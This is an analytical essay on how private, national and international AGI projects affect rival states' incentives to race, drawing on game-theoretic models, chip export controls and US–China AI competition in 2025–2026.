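# Joint, national and private AGI projects and how each affects rival powers' incentives to race

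## Three ways to build AGI and three kinds of race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Private companies could build it, or one government, or several governments working together. The choice matters even to states that have no part in it, because a government that sees someone else approaching AGI may race, either by starting its own programme or by speeding up an existing one and taking less care over it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make the usual objection to racing, which is that developers in a hurry are less cautious, do less of the research needed to control their systems, and may miss warnings that something is wrong.

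Some authors set a higher bar for the term AGI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reserves it for systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now, including experts. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Much of the worry about who builds AGI comes from the idea that superintelligence would quickly follow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AGI sped up AI research enough, the first project to build it might become a de facto world government. It also allows that bottlenecks could slow progress and competitors could soon catch up. A rival government may plan against the first outcome even if it thinks that outcome unlikely.

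Two ingredients of an AI programme matter especially to other states. One is compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI, which is bulky and very expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of training a leading model at $10–100 million and expected it to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. He also estimated that the cluster of chips for such a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 took some 10,000 times the compute of its GPT-2, and Belfield thought another jump of that size possible by 2030, at a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. These are extrapolations, and he concedes that his proposals lose much of their point if more compute stops producing better models. Still, people discuss sharing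 the cost of AI projects because the sums involved are so large.

The other ingredient is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a state can spend hundreds of billions building a lead and lose much of that lead in one theft.

### The arrangements

The ways of building AGI differ in who pays, who decides, who may use the result, and who is left out. The table splits joint projects into those that include China and those that don't, because China's participation changes nearly everything about them.

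| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who may use the result | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development | Investors, lenders, customers | Executives and boards, within the law | Customers, or the few the company selects | Anyone the company or its government refuses |
| National project | Mostly one country's taxpayers | That country's government | Its own agencies first, then whomever it licenses | Other states, sometimes allies too |
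| Allied joint project | The United States and friendly states, often with private capital | Member governments, with most weight for the United States | Members, on agreed terms | China, and other outsiders unless members offer them terms |
| Joint project with rivals | The United States, China and any other members | Members, under rules that both powers accept | Members, on agreed terms | States that refuse to join or fail to qualify |

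In private development, companies build AGI for profit, with or without regulation. A company may still choose not to sell its best system to everyone. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the American company Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because the model was skilled at cyber operations, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

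In a national project, one government directs the work and largely funds it. The standard comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Friendly states that help such a project can still be excluded from it. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and some of their scientists, as Belfield notes, but had no part in the decisions, and the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

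A joint project has several governments as sponsors and overseers. Forethought asks that the oversight be meaningful, but proposals differ in how much control they give the partners. In the partnership of allies Belfield envisages, Washington would probably make the decisions and only notify or consult the others, who could object beforehand or leave afterwards. That looks close to a national project with foreign participants. Forethought's plan would let the other founding members block the largest decisions. Belfield and Forethought would both call their projects international, but an outsider worried about what Washington might do with AGI has reason to treat them differently.

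An allied project could also admit rivals later. Forethought leaves China off the list of founders because it presumes Washington would refuse to include it, but would encourage China to join later. Belfield thinks a collaboration between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable", since AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is high.

### Mixtures

Few real programmes would fit a single row of the table. The Cairo Review treats government control of AI companies as a continuum that ends in formal seizure. Short of seizure, a government can demand reports and test results, then a say over which models a company releases and to whom, then priority access to its chips and secure facilities for classified work, while shareholders keep their shares. American policy in 2026 had moved partway towards greater control. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day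 channel for companies to give federal agencies access to new models before release, and the government had temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already judged ready. China starts with stronger supervision of its companies. It can steer them through procurement, model registration and the allocation of compute, so it has less need to own them.

Public-private partnerships are further along the same spectrum. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors under a programme that Washington leads and allied governments help to fund. A government project run by private contractors can look almost the same in day-to-day work. Even Forethought's intergovernmental body would hire a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the development. The same engineers might therefore build AGI in the same buildings under any of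 these arrangements, but who can tell them to stop and who gets the finished model would differ. Barnett and Scher, who describe four future scenarios, likewise expect reality to be some mix of them.

### Three races

"The AI race" can mean a race between companies in one country, between friendly states, or between adversaries, and people often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Companies in one country race for customers and investment. Their shareholders want returns and their cash is finite, so delay hurts them directly. But they share one government, which can set rules for all of them at once. This kind of competition can also help safety in some ways. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors scrutinise one another's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible, and that customers who can recognise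 a safer product may pay for it.

Friendly states race for different reasons. South Korea, for example, has little cause to expect an attack from an American AGI, but it could well expect to lose any say over the technology and most of the income from it. Belfield imagines that if Washington insisted on going alone, its allies could pool Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia in a project of their own. He thinks they would much prefer to join an American project, and he doubts that East Asian states could risk antagonizing the country that defends them. Threatening to start their own project may therefore be more useful to allies in negotiations than actually building one.

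In a race between adversaries, above all the United States and China, each side fears a greater loss than in the other kinds of race. Each may suspect that the other would use AGI to undermine its security or independence. No government can impose rules on both, and each has reason to hide what it is doing. Caution is hardest here because a state that slows down cannot easily check whether its adversary has done the same.

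Comparisons that don't separate these races are hard to use. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects by how "non-adversarial" each would be, with the allied project first and the national one last. He means the absence of harmful race dynamics in general, so each rank combines the commercial pressure on a company with the alarm of a foreign state. Barnett and Scher assess the two separately. They think private development with light regulation brings corporate racing but provokes other countries less, while an American national project brings an arms race. Both assessments rest on judgment, not measurement, but Barnett and Scher do specify which race they expect to get worse.

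If the US government merged all the American laboratories into one project, the race between companies would end, apart from some rivalry between teams inside the project. The gain might be smaller than it sounds, since regulation could have tempered that race anyway. The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Forethought begins with the hopeful argument that a merged project could pool its compute, move faster and lengthen the American lead, which would give the US time to pause when its systems become dangerous.

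China's response could undo the benefits of the merger. Hypothetically, if the United States is twelve months ahead and the merger brings its AGI forward by six months, its lead grows to eighteen. But if China is alarmed, merges its own laboratories and gains eight months, the lead shrinks to ten, and both countries reach AGI sooner than they would have without the mergers. China might also try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. The merged American project might lose speed to bureaucracy. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it awkward to stop for safety at the decisive moment, however long its lead.

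Forethought calls the net effect on racing between the United States and China unclear, but guesses that racing would probably intensify. This reasoning comes from a rough research note, and no merger of laboratories on this scale has tested it. Still, it shows that a merger can end the race between laboratories while intensifying the race between countries. The hopeful argument addresses how a longer lead would change American incentives, but does not account for Chinese incentives, which determine whether the lead grows.

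### Where the proposals came from

Most of these ideas came from analogies with earlier projects. Calls for a "CERN for AI" go back to at least 2019 and borrow from the European particle-physics laboratory, whose members pooled their money once accelerators had outgrown the budgets of small countries. The resemblance is mainly in cost. CERN's work has no significant military use, which is why Belfield, who takes up the idea, prefers the F-35 as a guide. The label is also used for quite different proposals. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants an institutional response from scientists to AI's advances in mathematics, which is a separate matter from building AGI. The Manhattan Project was the model for a national effort. A commission of the US Congress called for an American AGI programme on that pattern in 2024, and the White House has since tied its Genesis Mission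 for AI to the same precedent. In Caixin's column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects that AI grew up in the private sector, out of search engines and advertising algorithms, and that the wartime parallel makes the present danger look tidier than it is. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that nuclear analogies have misled AI policy. Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and partner countries began to run communications satellites together in the 1960s.

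None of these analogies is enough to predict how a government outside the project would behave. Such a government can see chip purchases, construction sites, secrecy rules and lists of members, but it has to guess the intentions behind them. According to The Cairo Review, such guesses already go wrong, with Chinese and American analysts each treating the other side's partial controls over its companies as proof of a military programme. A middle power, a state such as the United Kingdom, France, Japan or South Korea that has useful AI resources but too few to lead alone, has to make the same guesses with fewer means to respond. For each way of building AGI, the question is therefore what a rival state sees, what it expects to happen to it if someone else builds AGI first, and whether it ends up with more or less reason to build AGI itself.

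## What makes a state start or speed up its own programme

A government deciding whether to build AGI compares what would happen if it tried with what would happen if it left the work to others. Both outcomes depend on what its rivals do, and the rivals are making the same comparison. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, reduces the problem to a few quantities. Its models show which beliefs a decision to race depends on. They can't forecast what Beijing or Washington will do, because they are much simpler than any real government's reasoning and no AGI race has yet run its course to test them.

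### A game between two countries

The simplest model comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which gains speed by diverting resources from reducing risk. The countries choose once, at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Exactly one of them then builds AGI. The paper defines AGI as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks, and assumes that it marks a sharp break with earlier AI.

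The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff A, which covers everything from new markets to military power. The other receives a second-place payoff B, its gains from adopting what the first country has built. The difference A − B is the first-mover advantage. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 1 − x and the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half.

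Haste also has a price. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm H when AGI arrives. H stands for the risks of an uncontrolled system, of new weapons in the wrong hands and of instability between great powers. (RAND's own symbol for it is c, which below stands for the cost of a programme.)

The table gives a country's expected payoff in each case. Its last two columns use the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

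| The country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If H = 10 | If H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − H | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − H | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − H | 50 | 30 |

If the rival holds back, accelerating raises the country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 80 = 16. It also causes harm H to both countries, so the country accelerates only if H is less than 16. If the rival accelerates, joining in raises the country's chance from 0.3 back to 0.5, which is again worth 16. This adds no further harm, because the rival's acceleration has already caused H, so the country does better to accelerate however large H is.

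When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than H, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With H at 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (66 rather than 60) or accelerates (50 rather than 34). Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, when holding back would have given them 60 each. An unenforced promise of restraint would fail because each side would gain by breaking it.

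When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than H, the game becomes a coordination game. With H at 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 60 rather than 46), while a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating (30 rather than 14). Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. The greater danger makes cooperation possible, but two countries that mistrust each other could still both accelerate and get 30 each.

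All of this assumes that cutting corners on safety helps a country win. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider the opposite case, where x is more than one half and caution is faster. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does. They think this case is unlikely, but allow that hasty development could cause small accidents, leading to a public backlash that stalls the country that hurried.

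### When the game goes on for years

In practice governments revise their plans as AI improves, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no known end, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. AGI weakens that threat because its arrival ends the game, leaving no later round for retaliation. In RAND's version, every round has some chance of producing AGI. If none arrives, both countries collect an interim return on the AI they have built so far and play again.

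For countries that fix on one strategy and keep to it, mutual restraint holds if

(1 − r)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − H] < r(M − L)

Here r is the chance that a round ends without AGI, M is a country's interim return when both hold back, and L is what it would get by accelerating alone. With H at 10, as in the example above, the temptation in square brackets equals 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than acceleration to outweigh that temptation. The required difference rises to 6 at 50 per cent and 54 at 90 per cent. Whenever the temptation is greater than zero, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

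Restraint may not bring better returns in the meantime either, since a faster programme may also win customers sooner, which would add to the temptation to accelerate. The threat of retaliation can still help. Under a policy known as grim trigger, both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI looks distant enough, this works so long as each country gains more from a round of mutual restraint than from a round of mutual acceleration. Each country must also notice when the other has sped up, which may be difficult if the work is secret.

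### Who the players are

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many simplifications. In their model, both countries have the same information and the same opinion of the risks, and two hasty programmes are no more dangerous than one. Coming second is also never better than coming first, although in practice a follower might easily learn from the leader's mistakes.

The model leaves out who inside each country builds AGI, which is its most serious gap for comparing private, national and joint projects. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices and can always speed up by shifting resources away from safety. A country with five competing laboratories and a country with one state programme would be in the same row of the table.

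In practice, people with narrower interests make the decisions. A company's shareholders might receive much of A while other people bear most of H, so the company may accelerate against its government's wishes. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that builds on RAND's model, note that the ruling party in Washington has to think about the next presidential election and may choose short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest. Changing who builds AGI can change who makes the decision and what values of A, B, x and H that person has in mind, whereas the RAND game takes those values as given.

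### A dilemma of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that the United States and China would be playing the coordination game if they understood the stakes. By restraint they mean not building superintelligence, whereas RAND's cautious countries still build AGI, only more carefully. They start from two premises that advocates of racing hold: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises make a race dangerous even for the state that is winning.

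The advantage would be decisive only if it defeated nuclear deterrence, and a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might attack the data centres before the system was ready. The advantage would also have to appear quickly, since a gradual advance would give others time to catch up. But a sudden jump in capability leaves very little time to work out how to control the system. Whoever commanded a system stronger than foreign armies would also be stronger than the courts and legislature at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

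Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that raced alone would do badly. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. RAND's payoffs give a more general threshold of (0.5 − x)(A − B)/H. In the example with A = 100 and B = 20, the threshold is 53 per cent if H is 30, but only 16 per cent if H is 100. If H is 10, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent, so no amount of trust would be enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim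 that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, provided both sides think a race would be terrible.

In another of their examples, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence no better than a loss of control, so it builds, despite the danger to everyone. If the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent, Washington should hold back, even if its fears about both outcomes stayed the same.

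### Beliefs that change the game

Whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how it weighs the first-mover advantage against the danger of rushing, and on how much it thinks rushing would speed up its programme. People disagree about all three.

A state has more reason to race if it fears coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that losing would be much less frightening if AGI did not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, doubts that AGI would allow a safe attack on a nuclear-armed state. The defender could use decoys and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, China could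 come second and still deter an invasion, so its B is higher than advocates of racing suppose. This is less reassuring for Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons of their own. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. A sound technical case for a high B will therefore slow a race only if leaders accept it.

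A government that cares mostly about its position relative to others will see a large gap between coming first and coming second. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents such a government's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A pause that the rival doesn't match therefore reduces the government's security immediately, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, and a state that reasoned this way would race because it had left that possibility out. A government that came to fear losing control of its own system would have reason to include it.

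It isn't clear how much governments fear this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. Their polls are of Americans, though, so they aren't evidence of opinion in Beijing. Most of the official action they cite is from 2023 and 2024, before the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

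Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who think superintelligence would bring total dominance. An AI that offered a large but limited advantage would carry less of the danger Katzke and Futerman describe but might still be tempting, so a prisoner's dilemma is most plausible in that case. The threat to democracy may also matter less to leaders than to their citizens. A leader who expected to control the system personally might not mind the concentration of power, and China is not a liberal democracy, so its leaders would not be risking one.

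### Danger that fails to deter

In the RAND game, a large enough harm makes restraint possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, the size of the harm may make no difference. The AGI in Tan's model does all human cognitive work at superhuman speed, which puts it close to superintelligence. One state deploys it first and pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and produces value V, with a share S going to the follower and the rest to the leader. Otherwise, both states suffer the same ruinous harm, H.

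Leader's payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)H − I

Follower's payoff: SπV − (1 − π)H

The term containing H is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the ruin would be.

The RAND game has the same feature, since acceleration is always the best reply to acceleration. Tan compares going first with letting a rival go first at the same moment and with the same safeguards, and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. As Tan notes, Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while his model starts with the race already under way. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that fear of catastrophe can support an agreement only while states still believe their rivals might hold back.

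A state has less reason to deploy first when the follower gets a larger share of the value. Raising the follower's share from zero to 40 per cent makes the total value at which a state would deploy five times as high. If the two states split the value equally, neither has a reason to go first.

Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. For such a state, a greater danger strengthens the incentive to race. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70 per cent. Going first would then cut the chance of ruin by 20 percentage points, which adds a fifth of H to the government's incentive to hurry. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of losing control will restrain governments, but it can make a government that is confident in its own safeguards speed up.

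### Leaders and laggards

The two countries in RAND's model start level, but Roussel and colleagues allow one to have a lead. In their model, each state either races or pauses to make its work safe. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, and they measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

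In a model of two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest decided largely by capability, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's payoff, the threshold drops to about 0.8, so a pause can hold even when the states fear catastrophe less.

The results differ if one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both act alike. The leader will pause, whatever the other does, once a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as that, because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake a rival that has slowed down. The exact figures matter little, since they depend on invented settings and a contest that ends with the first winner. But the gap between them shows why a leading country can't assume that a country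 behind it will be cautious too.

### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) was the first formal model of this kind of race. It assumes that every team is already racing and chooses how careful to be, so it doesn't address whether a team should enter.

Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore corresponds to the first-mover advantage, A − B, when A is set at 1.

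The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas when capability ranges from 0 to 2, and so can count for up to twice as much as caution.

| Race | No team knows any team's capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

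In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when there is more enmity between them, and usually when there are more teams. They therefore suggest merging groups into joint projects, which could reduce both enmity and the number of teams. But the model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, so it can't represent a merger that brings some teams together and alarms the rest. For example, a merger of American teams that alarmed China would reduce the number of teams but increase enmity between the two countries.

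In the model, knowing more about capabilities generally makes disaster more likely. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose their precautions for an average contest. When capabilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. If its lead is 0.4 and enmity is 1, it sets its safety at 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster, because more caution would risk losing to the second-placed team. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

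This seems to count against the openness that a trust dilemma calls for, but the effect of openness depends on what states learn about each other. A state that knows its rival is keeping an agreement has a reason to keep it too, while a state that knows its rival is three months behind, with no agreement in place, has a reason to hurry. An inspection could easily reveal both whether a rival is complying and how far it has got. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that a long period in which nobody knows how far others have got would invite miscalculation, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She is concerned about war through misunderstanding, while Armstrong and colleagues are concerned about accidents through haste, so greater openness might reduce the first danger and increase the second.

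### A rule for a single state

Apart from Tan's, these models charge a state nothing for taking part, beyond the added danger. For a middle power, or any state without a serious programme, the expense may decide the matter. The following rule is only an illustration and comes from none of these papers. Let p be a state's chance of reaching AGI first if it runs an independent programme, meaning its own effort outside any joint project, and let c be what that programme costs. If the state stays out, someone else builds AGI and it receives B. If it tries, it receives A with probability p and B otherwise, and it pays c either way. Trying is the better choice when

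p(A − B) > c

Suppose A = 100, p = 0.3 and c = 15. If the state expects a second-place payoff of B = 20, then p(A − B) = 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than 15, and it builds. If it expects B = 60, then p(A − B) = 0.3 × 40 = 12, and it stays out. The decision changes at B = 50. A state with the same technology and budget can therefore decide differently depending on what it expects to happen to it if someone else wins.

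A state can also stay out because it has little chance of winning. With B back at 20 but p at only 0.1, the left side is 8, and an independent programme isn't worth its cost. The state may still be dissatisfied, because it expects to end up with 20 while someone else has 100, and it may turn to sabotage, which the rule omits.

For a state that already has a programme, the decision to speed up depends on how much going faster would raise its chance of winning and how much extra it would cost. RAND's condition has this form, with 0.5 − x as the extra chance and H as the cost. This helps to explain why a laggard may race in Roussel and colleagues' model even when the rule would keep out a newcomer with the same odds. The laggard has already paid for its laboratories and chips, so going faster may cost it little.

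The rule also ignores catastrophe, but it can easily be extended to include it. In the first case, the left side was 24 and the cost was 15. Suppose that entering the race would raise the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and that the state values avoiding the disaster at 200. That adds 10 to the cost, bringing it to 25, which is more than 24, so the state no longer builds. Only the increase in risk counts, so a state that thinks others will run the same risk whatever it does adds nothing for catastrophe and builds as before. This is a simpler form of Tan's point.

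### What an arrangement can change

Who builds AGI, and on what terms, can change every quantity in the rule. A leading project can lower a rival's p by pulling further ahead, or raise it if its model weights are stolen. It can raise c by denying the rival chips and researchers. A joint project can also raise c for its own members, who would have to give up their place in it to build alone. If even the winner has to accept limits on how it uses AGI, A falls. B rises if a state that comes second can expect access to the technology and safety from coercion, but a promise of either raises B only to the extent that the state believes it.

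A government acts on its own estimates of all these factors, and those estimates depend on what it knows. It may guess that B is close to zero if it can't see inside a foreign project, but access could also reveal that it has a better chance of winning than it thought.

These quantities can change together, so a measure that weakens a rival can still give it a reason to race. The state that expected a second-place payoff of 60 stayed out because 0.3 × 40 = 12 was less than its cost of 15. Suppose the leading country then restricts chip sales, which lowers the state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.2. If the state also sees the restrictions as hostile and lowers its estimate of B from 60 to 20, the left side becomes 0.2 × 80 = 16. The state now has a reason to race despite its lower chance of winning, unless the restrictions also raise the cost of its programme above 16.

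## Private development as a rival state sees it

When companies lead AGI development, a foreign government can watch much of what they do, because companies publish prices and release dates and seek customers abroad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, which suggests a business more than a weapons programme. But the foreign government also knows that Washington could take control of the models or block their sale at short notice.

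Barnett and Scher think lightly regulated companies alarm other countries less than a national project would, and Belfield ranks private development between an allied project and a national one. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer a partial test of these judgments, because American companies and the US government did many things that other states could react to.

### What the runner-up gets

Private development can reduce a rival state's incentive to race mainly by raising what that state gains if it finishes second. A company that wants revenue has reason to sell widely, and a state whose firms can buy the product gets much of the benefit without paying for its own programme. Open-weight models widen access further, because anyone can download and run the published weights, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

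The value of this depends on how far such models trail the best ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the lag of open-weight models at three to six months in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites that figure and adds two months, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months first. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a batch of Chinese models that came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

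For a middle power, this is a strong argument against building alone. In the earlier example, a state stayed out once it expected coming second to be worth more than half as much as winning. A government that expects to download something nearly as good as AGI within a year may well expect a payoff that high. The model would often be Chinese, so the government might exchange one dependence for another, but it could at least keep the copy.

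A rival has less reason for comfort if progress speeds up. A seven-month lag hardly matters in office software, but it could be decisive if AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI. Companies also restrict access to their most dangerous products more tightly. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its Mythos model to another 150 organisations but was still withholding it from everyone else. If companies withhold the models that matter most to national security, a rival can infer little from wide sales of ordinary models about whether it could buy AGI.

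The gap may also be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index of AI ability, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that the lag could reach nine months. The index had recently changed its method in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models, so part of the difference may come from that change.

### Cheap copying

Chinese companies stay as close to American ones as they do partly by learning from them, including through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more capable model. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.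 The evidence for this estimate is scarce, and includes experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, denies that its gains came from distillation.

ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another but doesn't get in front that way. In the decision rule, distillation lowers the cost of a programme that aims to stay close, but adds much less to its chance of coming first. It may even make a state content to follow. Lawfare adds that a leader who speeds up often helps competitors catch up, because knowledge is hard to contain. For instance, Google published its design for the transformer, which helped OpenAI overtake Google.

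A rival that stole the leader's model weights could catch up, so poor security gives the rival a reason to keep laboratories and data centres ready to use them. Poor security also gives the leader a reason to hurry, because its lead may not last.

American companies have begun to block distillation, the easier route. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Anthropic's Claude through overseas proxies. If the defences hold, a Chinese government that was content to follow will have to accept a wider gap or pay for more original research.

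### Companies that race each other

The historian Ferguson (2026) calls both the race between companies and the race between superpowers barely controlled. The race between companies affects the race between superpowers even if no company is thinking about China. A Chinese official sees American AI improve every few months, and it matters little to that official whether the pressure to move fast comes from shareholders or the Pentagon.

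The commercial race also makes restraint harder to justify in a trust dilemma. If American companies are mainly racing each other, they would carry on even if China slowed down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues in one passage that the existing race to AGI is mostly of this kind. If so, Beijing can't secure American restraint by slowing down unless Washington is willing to restrain the companies.

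### Access that can be withdrawn

A rival state that finishes second can benefit from buying the winner's technology only as long as the winner will sell. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models in China. The American government has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies worked around the limits by renting computers abroad and buying smuggled chips. Rented computers provided nearly a quarter of China's compute supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

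The US government then moved to restrict the rentals with a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already providing such services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes the early effects. Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, was late, and one source told Reuters that it might not be released until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute.

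So the controls appear to reduce China's chance of coming first, at least for now, but they also push it to supply itself. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Alibaba expects to train more of its models on hardware from its own subsidiary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but that domestic hardware could make China's industry less vulnerable over time. China is still far from supplying itself. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, can use only a fifth of its output of a type of AI memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022.

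In the earlier example, a state had a reason to race because it saw chip restrictions as hostile. Beijing sees them that way too, and accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly in AI, ABC News reports. But the controls may not be Beijing's only reason to race, because China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a chip that Washington had approved for sale, to make its companies use domestic ones. Beijing either wants independence for its own sake or doesn't trust Washington to keep allowing the sales.

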